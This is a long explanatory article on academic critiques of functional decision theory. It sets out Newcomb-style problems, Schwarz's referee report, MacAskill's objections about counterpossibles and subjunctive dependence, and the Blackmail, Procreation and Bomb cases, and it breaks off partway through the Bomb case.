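# Academic critiques of functional and timeless decision theory: Schwarz, MacAskill and others

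## What does functional decision theory say, and how did philosophers receive it?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They presented it as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories that philosophers mostly argue about. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function. She chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account every case where someone computes or predicts that function. The few academic philosophers who have written about the theory at length have mostly rejected it.

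### Newcomb's problem and the older theories

All three theories use the same arithmetic. An agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it. To get the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability if she does the act, and adds up the results. She then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If dollars measure utility, as they do in every example below, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of $50.

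Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows why the words "if she does the act" cause trouble. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time guessed what she would do, and put the $1,000,000 in box B only if it guessed that she would one-box. The predictor has since left.

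Suppose the agent lets the prediction vary with her choice. If she one-boxes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, there is a 99% chance that box B is empty and she leaves with $1,000, and a 1% chance that the predictor was wrong and she leaves with $1,001,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $990 + $10,010 = $11,000, far less than one-boxing, so she should one-box.

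But the money is already in box B or it isn't. If she holds the contents fixed and writes p for the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p, since she also gets box A.

EDT recommends taking only box B. An EDT agent picks the act with the highest expected utility given that she performs it, and one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full. A CDT agent considers only what her act causes. Nothing she does now can change what is in box B, so she takes both boxes. Because the predictor can foresee this, she usually gets only $1,000.

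Causal decision theorists have a standard case against EDT, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and the agent cannot tell whether she has it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, while the CDT agent sees that refraining protects nobody and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares side with CDT here and with EDT in Newcomb's problem, and they wanted a single rule that gives both answers. (They also think the lesion case is badly confused, since it needs an agent who doesn't know her own desires, and they kept it mainly for its history.)

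### What FDT varies and what it holds fixed

Yudkowsky and Soares write the expected utility of an act in a form that all three theories share:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, o runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is the utility of each. The hooked arrow stands for the supposition, so that P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of outcome o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after observing x. The theories differ over how to build that scenario:

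- An EDT agent uses ordinary conditional probability, P(o | x, a). Everything that correlates with the act shifts along with it.
- A CDT agent starts from a map of what causes what. She sets her act to a by hand and recalculates only what lies causally downstream. The prediction, which came earlier, keeps its old probability.
- An FDT agent leaves the physical act alone and sets the output of her decision function, given x, to a. She then recalculates everything that depends on that output and holds the rest fixed.

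Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation in this last reading subjunctive dependence, and illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would not change the other's color.

A good predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the second calculator, because the predictor uses a model of the agent's decision function to predict her choice. The FDT agent therefore treats the prediction as changing with her output. She calculates an expected $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so she one-boxes, though she doesn't believe that she is sending a signal into the past. The lesion contains no model of her decision function, so she holds the chance of cancer fixed and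 smokes. This reasoning requires her to suppose something mathematically impossible, that a function returns an output it does not in fact return. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

FDT descends from timeless decision theory (TDT). Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) had already represented the decision-maker as a computation that may be correlated with others. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2017), TDT mistakenly conditioned on observations, and FDT generalises updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy (a rule assigning an act to each thing she might observe) with the highest expected utility by the probabilities she held before observing anything. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, later said that MIRI meant "FDT" as an umbrella term for theories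 of this family, and that its vagueness was partly deliberate.

Even FDT's proponents disagree about which theories the name covers. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, Demski counts TDT as a version of FDT, but Bensinger thinks the name was never meant to include it. Soares recalls there that Dai declined to co-author the 2017 paper, partly because he did not accept its focus on causal-style graphs. The critics needed a definite version to assess, so they used the one in the paper.

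### Paying the driver, leaving the thousand

In Newcomb's problem, FDT does no better than EDT. It disagrees with both EDT and CDT in a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, she must decide whether to pay.

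The CDT agent won't pay, since the ride is over and paying brings her nothing. The EDT agent won't pay either, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she had paid would only mean learning that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

The FDT agent pays, because what the driver saw in her face depended on what her decision function outputs for the input "safe in the city, driver waiting". If the driver is right about 99% of people, both those who would pay and those who would refuse, then the expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for an output of "pay" and $990,000 for an output of "refuse". It is peculiar that she does this calculation when she is already safe in the city. A CDT or EDT agent uses what she observes to rule out the scenarios that did not happen.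 An FDT agent uses the observation only to identify her function's input, and she still counts the scenario in which she never left the desert.

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, makes this harder to accept. The agent can now see inside both boxes. The predictor has put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes.

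The FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in box A. If her function outputs "one-box" when she sees a full box B, the predictor gets this right 99% of the time and she collects the million. The other 1% of the time, she finds box B empty and takes the $1,000 from box A, so she averages $990,010. If the function outputs "two-box", she sees a full box only 1% of the time and averages $11,000. Both averages include the cases where box B is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

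Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this may seem strange, but argue that the two cases have the same structure. In both, somebody confers a benefit worth a million if and only if they predict that the agent will afterwards give up a thousand. Anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes is, they suggest, reacting to the framing, with cash in plain view in one story and death in the desert in the other, and perhaps also to a moral debt to the driver. That seems a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't settle which answer should change. A philosopher who feels sure about taking both boxes can conclude that paying the driver is decent rather than rational. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore offer further arguments. They say that CDT and EDT agents would choose to be bound to one-boxing if warned in time. They give most weight to the claim that FDT agents end up with more utility, which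 the critics dispute.

### The referee's report and what followed

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, was one of the referees when Yudkowsky and Soares sent their paper to a philosophy journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) explains that he doesn't normally publish his referee reports but made an exception for this one. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it.

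Schwarz thinks that FDT is wrong and, separately, that the paper was not fit to publish. He finds the theory's advice in cases like the transparent boxes "insane", though he allows that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also doubts that FDT agents do better. He did not base his recommendation on these objections to the theory because, as he remarks, "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers".

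He thought the paper made a significant point but fell short of ordinary professional standards, because it was not clearly written, well placed in the literature or coherently argued. In his view, it ignored Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, two earlier proposals that resemble FDT and start from the same sort of case. (The public version does include a 1994 work by Gauthier in a list of forerunners, but doesn't explain how FDT relates to it.) He also objected that the paper relied on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's comparatively sketchy formulation of CDT and passed over nearly all of philosophers' detailed ones.

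Schwarz also found mistakes in what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the rival theories. For example, they hold that an EDT agent choosing between $1 and $100 must take the $1 if she is already certain she will. Schwarz had to guess at their reasoning. Perhaps they think the expected utility of taking the $100 is undefined, because one can't conditionalise on an event of probability zero, and that any number is better than an undefined one. He replies that many philosophers and mathematicians reject the first step, and that he can't see why anyone would accept the second.

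The public version of the paper mostly supports his guess, since Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate in their definition of EDT that the agent does not consider acts of probability zero. The absurd result follows from that stipulation, which a defender of EDT can drop. Their case against EDT doesn't rest entirely on it, because they add a variant in which the agent takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray flips her choice, and then owes $1,000 for a hospital check-up. In this variant, taking the $100 has a small positive probability but is still bad news, so she takes the $1 instead.

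Schwarz denied that the journal had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. Leading philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have got in after a few more rounds of major revisions. One commenter under *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the major news in Schwarz's critique was that such a well-qualified philosopher had found the paper potentially publishable at all.

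The other much-cited critique, William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), grew out of the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion for a quick way to get at a long-running disagreement. Many people in the "rationality community", the circle around Yudkowsky's writings and the LessWrong forum, took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not. MacAskill, a philosopher, counts himself among the academics but says he is "not much of a decision theorist", and he apologises for being sloppier than he would be in a philosophy paper. He criticised the 2017 paper and judged its problems fatal to FDT in its current form. Demski's remark about the umbrella term comes from a reply beneath the critique.

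Meanwhile, a second paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, passed peer review. MIRI announced it in March 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version in May 2020. Levinstein and Soares (2020) present FDT as a theory that escapes the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. The 2017 abstract had called these counterexamples "fatal", but the published abstract dropped the word. In an anonymised text of the paper, they concede that a full statement of FDT needs an account of logically impossible suppositions and another of similarity between algorithms, and they leave both to future work. A leading journal was willing to publish the theory, but publishing a theory is not the same as endorsing it, as Schwarz's remark about published papers suggests.

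FDT has kept its standing on LessWrong, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) calls it the community's main decision theory. It appears to have persuaded few academics, if any. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) writes in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that "literally zero" academic decision theorists accept it. The post originally named Levinstein as the one exception, but the blogger corrected it to say that he does not hold the theory. Levinstein's undated University of Illinois staff profile, *Ben Levinstein*, describes him as a proponent "on some days".

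One commenter objected that the blogger was counting the wrong people. The commenter claimed that the most accomplished philosophers now work at least partly at AI companies and research organisations outside the universities, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT. The commenter named none of these philosophers, and neither side cited a survey.

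## Is the theory defined well enough to give advice?

The critics' most basic complaint is that FDT is too incomplete to tell an agent what to do, because Yudkowsky and Soares left open how she should reason about what would happen if her decision function had a different output.

### What the agent supposes

An agent considering an act, A, might suppose either that she does A or that FDT outputs A for her problem. Schwarz found both ideas in the paper he refereed, and much of it seemed to him to rely on the first. If so, he argued, FDT is a special case of CDT, because several of the best-known causal decision theorists already define an act's expected utility by what would happen if the agent did it.

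Yudkowsky and Soares would then disagree with them only about what would happen, and their answers would be hard to believe. Suppose box B is transparent and empty. We would naturally say that if the agent took only box B, she would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say that she would get a million. Schwarz allows that this can be true on one reading if the predictor is very reliable, because box B would have been full had she been about to take only that box. But the ordinary reading, on which she would get nothing, is still available, and it is more prominent when the predictor is less reliable.

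Supposing that FDT outputs A is different from supposing that the agent does A, because if FDT outputs A, she may never get the chance to do it. In the transparent Newcomb problem, supposing that her function outputs "two-box" when she sees two full boxes mostly means imagining cases where she never sees them. Schwarz makes the same point with blackmail, where refusing to pay looks good only because blackmailers mostly leave refusers alone. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent did A. The public version of their paper still mixes the two ideas, since its final equation changes the function's output but its general formula for expected utility uses the scenario where the agent does A.

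This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a representation theorem published by the philosopher James Joyce in 1999 covers FDT. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as though she were maximising expected utility. Philosophers value such theorems because they support a decision theory from general principles and not just from intuitions about cases. Joyce left open how an agent judges what would happen under a supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT and FDT merely fill that gap in different ways.

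Schwarz replies that Joyce didn't leave it entirely open, because the theorem requires an agent who supposes A to be certain of A and to keep her probabilities coherent. An FDT agent isn't certain of A, since she can imagine cases where FDT outputs A and she doesn't do A. Schwarz also doubts that her probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something mathematically impossible. He regards a representation theorem as optional, so none of this refutes FDT, but it removes an argument for the theory unless someone can adapt the proof. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Joyce at length on CDT and EDT without checking whether FDT meets his conditions.

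Schwarz also asked why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who does A in this problem", which may be false, but no theorem rules it out. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea in the public version, which may differ from the one he refereed. An agent who follows their variant, FDT′, goes through a list of decision functions, works out how she would do if she used each one, and copies the best. They object that this does not avoid the problem. The predictor has modelled d, the function she actually uses, so she must still imagine a world where everyone who predicts d predicts as if it behaved like some other function.

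Their objection assumes that the predictor would still have modelled d if the agent had used a different function. A predictor who studied her would presumably have modelled whatever function she had, so Schwarz's supposition seems to work in Newcomb's problem. It works less well if a stranger on the far side of the universe happens to run the same function, because the stranger would be no different if the agent had been of another kind. Yudkowsky and Soares want subjunctive dependence to cover this case too. Schwarz's suggestion therefore looks like a usable theory, but a narrower one than FDT.

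### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A counterpossible is a supposition that something logically or mathematically impossible is true. Mathematicians make such suppositions in proofs by contradiction, for example when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent who reasoned like this would conclude that if FDT output "two-box", box B would be empty. She would also conclude that it would contain a million and, as Schwarz adds, a round square.

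She could decline to draw all the consequences, but then her probabilities stop making sense. If she supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 and remains certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, she is certain of rules which imply that the answer is 7336. An ordinary probability function doesn't allow this, since whatever follows from a certainty must also be certain. If she gives up the rules, she no longer knows whether 0 equals 1. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tried to picture the closest world in which a sum like this has a different answer. He thought it would have no atoms or electrons, because the laws of nature rest on mathematics, and so it would contain nothing of value.

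It is also unclear what else changes under the supposition. Philosophers have reasonable models for supposing that a particular event went differently at a particular time, but a claim about what FDT outputs has no time or place. Suppose FDT in fact outputs "one-box" in Newcomb's problem and "pay" in the desert case. When the agent imagines that it outputs "two-box", does it still output "pay"? If not, she might give up the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem partly to avoid losing the lift to the city in the desert case.

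Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when someone is predicting them and take this into account. They add that an FDT agent doesn't need a complete theory of impossible suppositions, only answers to questions such as how this predictor's prediction would change if FDT had a different output.

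The comparison with mathematicians helps less than it seems to, because a mathematician considering an unproved conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, whereas an FDT agent has to evaluate outputs that she may be able to prove her function won't return.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem in their formal statement of the theory by requiring a ready-made graph of what depends on the function's output, much like a CDT agent's map of causes. They would have preferred an operator that takes a mathematical sentence and updates the agent's beliefs to a scenario where it is true, but they didn't know how to define one. An agent who uses the graph never derives the consequences of a falsehood, so she never arrives at the round square. But her choice then depends on the graph, and she one-boxes only if it has an arrow from her function to the prediction. Pearl has explained how to learn a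 causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a similar method for subjunctive dependence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can supply one.

Demski offered a partial answer to the worry about incoherence in comments on a draft of MacAskill's critique. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. It doesn't require an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows, so it can be used where ordinary probability theory fails. But so far it has only produced a kind of evidential conditional, which is closer to EDT. Demski thought the remaining difficulty serious enough to seem damning, "provided one can avoid the difficulty in some other approach". Demski also pointed to a toy theory called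 modal UDT, in which a program considers possible worlds built from what it can prove. Modal UDT is fully defined, which is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't use the paper's graphs and so doesn't complete FDT.

### What depends on her decision?

MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't model the agent. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, for example, the predictor could rely only on where the agent comes from. It needn't be very accurate either, since an EDT agent who knew only its track record would one-box if it were right more than 50.05% of the time. Because this predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's decision function, an FDT agent would presumably treat the match between prediction and choice as mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT agents two-box in most versions of Newcomb's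 problem, the problem that motivates the theory.

Several people who replied beneath the critique thought that two-boxing was correct in this case, since leaving $1,000 behind can't make an English agent Scottish. Even an EDT agent should take both boxes if she knows her nationality and knows that the predictor looked at nothing else, because her choice then gives her no further evidence about box B. MacAskill had anticipated this reply, which Demski had suggested to him. He objected that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But it does depend on that for an agent who knows how the predictor works, so the Scots and the English are a poor example for his argument.

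He gives a harder case, in which the predictor knows how the agent has acted before. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor has some representation of her, but it can be as thin as "a set of notes on scratch-paper". It is unclear whether a list of her past choices would count. If she made them with the same function, they were its outputs for other inputs, so we again have to ask which other outputs change along with the one she is considering. Demski found even the nationality case less clear-cut than it looks. Suppose the agent two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she one-boxed, perhaps those Scots would too, and the prediction might shift a little, though perhaps not enough to matter. Demski was happy to treat such cases as requirements for a future account of dependence. That is a reasonable research plan, but it rather supports MacAskill's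 description of FDT as "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

MacAskill also argues that FDT needs a sharp distinction between predictors and other physical processes, and that no such distinction exists. In his example, a lesion inclines people to one-box and also, by some blind mechanism, puts money in box B. An FDT agent takes both boxes. If a person instead inspects the lesion and puts the money in, MacAskill presumes that the agent would one-box, because somebody is now making a prediction. But the person might hardly understand what they are doing, or the lesion might become more and more complicated until it resembled a predictor. At some point between the two cases, a tiny physical change would have to flip FDT's advice.

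A commenter who worked at MIRI denied that the inspector makes any difference, because the inspector reads the lesion, and the lesion still doesn't depend on the agent's decision. As for the lesion that slowly turns into a predictor, the commenter, Demski and others replied that every rule for picking the best option has points where a tiny change switches the choice. If a hotel keeps raising its price by a cent, a traveller will eventually switch to its rival.

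At that point, though, the two hotels are almost equally good, so switching makes little difference. The same is true of an FDT agent who is unsure whether the prediction depends on her function. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gains her $979,000 if it does and costs her $1,000 if it doesn't. She switches when the chance of dependence passes 1 in 980, where the two options are equally good. But if dependence is all or nothing, and she knows where the line falls, then a tiny physical change turns a $1,000 loss into a $979,000 gain. MacAskill finds this jump implausible, and the hotel comparison doesn't explain it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees. But they give no way to measure those degrees except the predictor's accuracy, which a lesion could match.

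MacAskill's last argument about dependence concerns an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that gives the same answers, except that it adds a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. The foreign calculator computes a different function if the foreigners use the sign as we do, but the same function in another notation if they use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact about which function it runs. Whether a predictor has run the agent's own decision function would then depend on an arbitrary reading of its symbols, and so would the advice to one-box.

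One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed relabelling turns either one's answers into the other's, and that this is enough for an FDT agent. If a simulation of her outputs its choices in French, she can still compare "one-box" and "une boîte" with "two-box" and "deux boîtes", and choose the better pair.

That deals with the calculators, but MacAskill also worries that too many processes will match the agent's decision function. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to interpret its states as the states of a program. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. The commenter replied that she should use only the interpretations relevant to the problem, but an account of subjunctive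 dependence ought to specify which ones are relevant.

### Does CDT have the same problem?

Some defenders of FDT reply that its rivals have the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent also imagines something impossible, because she imagines her physical act changing while the behaviour of her decision function stays fixed. Schwarz disputes this. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines their decision function outputting "one-box". He adds that the versions of CDT by David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't require impossible suppositions, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

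"Their decision function" can mean whichever function they run, and they might have run another. So the impossibility needn't return, even though a fixed function can't have a different output. Nor would an act that differed from the function's output have to contradict any theorem, since a muscle spasm could make a hand take one box when the function had output "two-box".

In the comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski argued more generally that CDT must face the problem too, because physics is mathematics, and supposing that a physical event went differently ultimately means supposing that some mathematics is different. Another commenter answered that physicists can often describe the world as a system whose state changes over time, and ask what it would do if its state were suddenly different. The sudden change violates a physical law, but the question is well defined. Demski agreed and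 withdrew the argument, conceding that one has to say more than "physics is math".

A more modest parallel still holds, because CDT agents also need to get a graph from somewhere, as Yudkowsky had noted in his 2010 paper. Pearl's methods are the obvious way to get one, but Demski wasn't sure that they favour CDT. A robot that repeatedly plays a game against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. Demski admitted that a graph learned in this way would be an "unprincipled accident". So CDT may be incomplete in some details, but its defenders can at least point to a worked-out method for ordinary cases.

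### Attempts at a repair

In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog revived these objections and added an argument against the most tempting repair. In this repair, the agent gives up impossible suppositions and asks how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm outputs A. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope for something similar, and Demski said that logical induction provides roughly this.

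The blogger objects that this turns FDT into updateless EDT, which applies EDT to the algorithm's output and ignores what the agent has since observed. Suppose a gene makes people likely to two-box, and the predictor only checks for the gene. If the agent learned that her algorithm one-boxes, she would become more confident that she lacks the gene and that box B is full. She would therefore one-box, though an FDT agent should take both boxes here. For the same reason, she would not smoke in the lesion case, which is the mistake Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to EDT.

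She might instead consider only how other algorithms vary with hers, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. The blogger responds by adding an algorithm that checks for the lesion, damages the health of anyone who has it and makes them more likely to smoke. She again refrains from smoking. FDT therefore needs a measure of how one algorithm depends on another that isn't just the correlation between their outputs, and the blogger doubts that there is one. Proponents were still looking for one. In March, Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) had addressed what "logical causality" is and why anyone needs it when they could use EDT.

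A commenter on the blogger's post answered with a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent can prove the dependence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent here is a program written in the language C, and she sits in a red room. Her twin, in a blue room, is the same program written in c, an invented language that swaps the roles of capital and small letters in C.

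She first assumes that FDT cooperates in her situation, and considers the full record of the computation that produces this output. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, the result is still the record of a valid computation. So FDT also cooperates for a player in a blue room whose twin is in a red one. Translating a program from C to c never changes its behaviour, so her twin cooperates too. By the same steps, if FDT defects in her situation, her twin defects. She can therefore choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and she cooperates.

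This proof doesn't rely on how often the two have agreed in the past, so it does supply a dependence that isn't just correlation. The same method covers the two calculators and any predictor that runs an exact copy or a mechanical translation of the agent's program. It requires the program to treat the two colours alike, since a line such as "defect if the room is red" would invalidate the swap. It doesn't cover a predictor whose rough model of the agent makes her right 99% of the time, unless someone can prove how the model's output is related to the agent's. It also doesn't cover the blogger's own example of a twin who is similar but not identical to the agent.

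Another difficulty is which proofs the agent may use. Once she can prove that FDT cooperates, she can also prove "if FDT defects, my twin cooperates", because anything follows from a false assumption. One reply in the same discussion is that she doesn't know what she will do while she is still working out the consequences. That seems right, but a complete theory would have to keep her from finding out before she has finished.

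*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post of July 2026, tries to handle the rougher cases without counterpossibles. It concedes that FDT as stated relies on an undefined notion of when two algorithms are the same. An agent who follows the pragmatic version starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for isomorphisms between her own decision process and things in the world, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, feeding two programs many inputs to see whether they ever diverge, or running randomised trials on somebody who claims to be a predictor. The match can be partial, as with two negotiators who react alike to a low offer but have little else in common. She estimates how likely each isomorphism is to be real, and acts on one only if doing so has higher expected utility than the CDT act.

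The agent finds no isomorphism between herself and her nationality or genes, so she takes both boxes when the predictor relies on those, but only one when the predictor simulates her. She ignores the US economy until someone shows her an isomorphism with it that she could exploit. The author accepts that the advice changes abruptly as predictors improve, and adds that it can change back. An agent clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation would take one box there and both in real life.

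This version does give advice, but it isn't quite the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An agent who follows it uses CDT whenever she can't find an isomorphism, so two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding isomorphisms. Once she finds one, she still evaluates her options by assuming that the other process will change with hers. Testing gives her evidence that the two match, and the author leaves it to "trained common sense" to decide when the evidence is enough. The author also admits that some predictors would defeat her, such as one who rewards her for choosing her second-best option instead of her best.

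## Are its verdicts unacceptable?

Where FDT does recommend an act, the critics think it is sometimes plainly the wrong one. In their examples, an agent already knows how each act will turn out for her, and FDT recommends the worse one.

### One dollar to a blackmailer

In a case Schwarz calls Blackmail, the agent has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer approaches only people he expects to pay, and his predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible. The agent is certain she will never face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT tells her to refuse, because if her function output "refuse", the blackmailer would probably have left her alone. Schwarz can't see how that is relevant, since the blackmailer hasn't left her alone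 and she can no longer change that.

Whether FDT really gives this advice depends on the numbers. Let L be the cost of ruin, c the blackmailer's demand, and p the chance that he predicts her correctly, whichever way she would respond. If her function outputs "pay", he approaches her with probability p and she expects to lose pc. If it outputs "refuse", he approaches her only by mistake, and she expects to lose (1 − p)L. Refusing is better when

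(1 − p)L < pc, or equivalently p > L/(L + c).

Heighn, who has defended FDT against several critics on LessWrong, set the loss from ruin at 9 and the demand at 1, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If ruin costs $100,000 and the demand is $1, the threshold is about 0.99999, so an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

In 2022 a commenter named James objected that Schwarz had overlooked the blackmailer's fallibility. If the blackmailer can make mistakes, James argued, an FDT agent pays any demand that is small enough, and the theory can be used to calculate how small. That is true of any blackmailer we are likely to meet. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, she pays up to about $1,010 to avoid losing $100,000. Schwarz replied that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer still produces the verdict he rejects. If the blackmailer makes one mistake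 in a million, refusing costs 10 cents on average and paying costs almost exactly $1, so the FDT agent refuses to pay $1 even when she is the one blackmailed by mistake and refusing will ruin her.

The LessWrong user dxu had offered another defence, that the person in Schwarz's story may not be real. If she is going to refuse, dxu argued, she is very likely just a hypothetical version of herself in an extremely improbable world. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood dxu's point, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

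### The father's decision

In Blackmail, the agent's decision function affects how someone predicts her. Schwarz designed another case, Procreation, to show that an FDT agent makes a broader supposition, that FDT recommends an act to everyone who follows it. The agent is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that a child would make her miserable, though she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none, and she would not exist. An FDT agent therefore has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent in her place recognizes that nothing can undo her own birth, so she remains childless and is happy.

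This verdict also depends on the payoffs and probabilities. Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life 1 and a happy life 10, and let q be the chance that her father's choice depended on the same output of FDT. Having a child gives her 1. Not having one gives her 10 if his choice was independent and 0 if it wasn't, for an expected value of 10(1 − q). Under FDT, she has the child only if q is above 0.9. If a miserable life were worth 5 to her, that threshold would fall to 0.5.

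Some commenters doubted that the case is possible. One, artifax, asked why the father had a child if it made him miserable. Presumably he was thinking of his own father, who was thinking of his, and so on back to an ancestor with no such father to think about. That ancestor would have chosen a happy life without children, so none of the others would exist. James objected that the two choices aren't symmetrical. The story gives the daughter a reason to have a child, but it doesn't make the father's existence depend on his choice, so he would have decided against it. Since he did have a child, something about his decision must have been different, and James thought that any such difference would break the link between the two choices.

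Schwarz replied that the daughter only needs reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. That seems enough to make the story coherent. The first person in the family to follow FDT could have had the same evidence about his own father, even if it was misleading in his case. He would have had a child for the same reason as his descendants, and each generation would have been miserable.

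Heighn objected that the comparison with CDT is unfair because, when the father follows FDT, an FDT daughter chooses between misery and never existing, while a CDT daughter chooses between misery and happiness. Heighn preferred a version in which the father follows whatever theory his child follows. FDT agents are then miserable, but most CDT agents are never born. The writer omnizoid replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that the FDT daughter could do better by following CDT. Heighn's version may compare the theories more fairly, but it doesn't make the verdict easier to accept, because the daughter still makes herself miserable for the sake of a birth that has already happened.

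Heighn accepted even stranger verdicts. In one of omnizoid's cases, a nearly perfect predictor creates only people he expects to cut off their own legs once they exist. Heighn agreed that an FDT agent would do it, because her decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head before he creates her. omnizoid answered that people decide only after they exist, when their existence is already certain. In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog proposed a version with a delay, in which a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes the agent from a deep sleep only if he expects her to cut off a leg thirty years later.

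### Burning to death to save $100

The best-known case comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In Bomb, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if the predictor expected her to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

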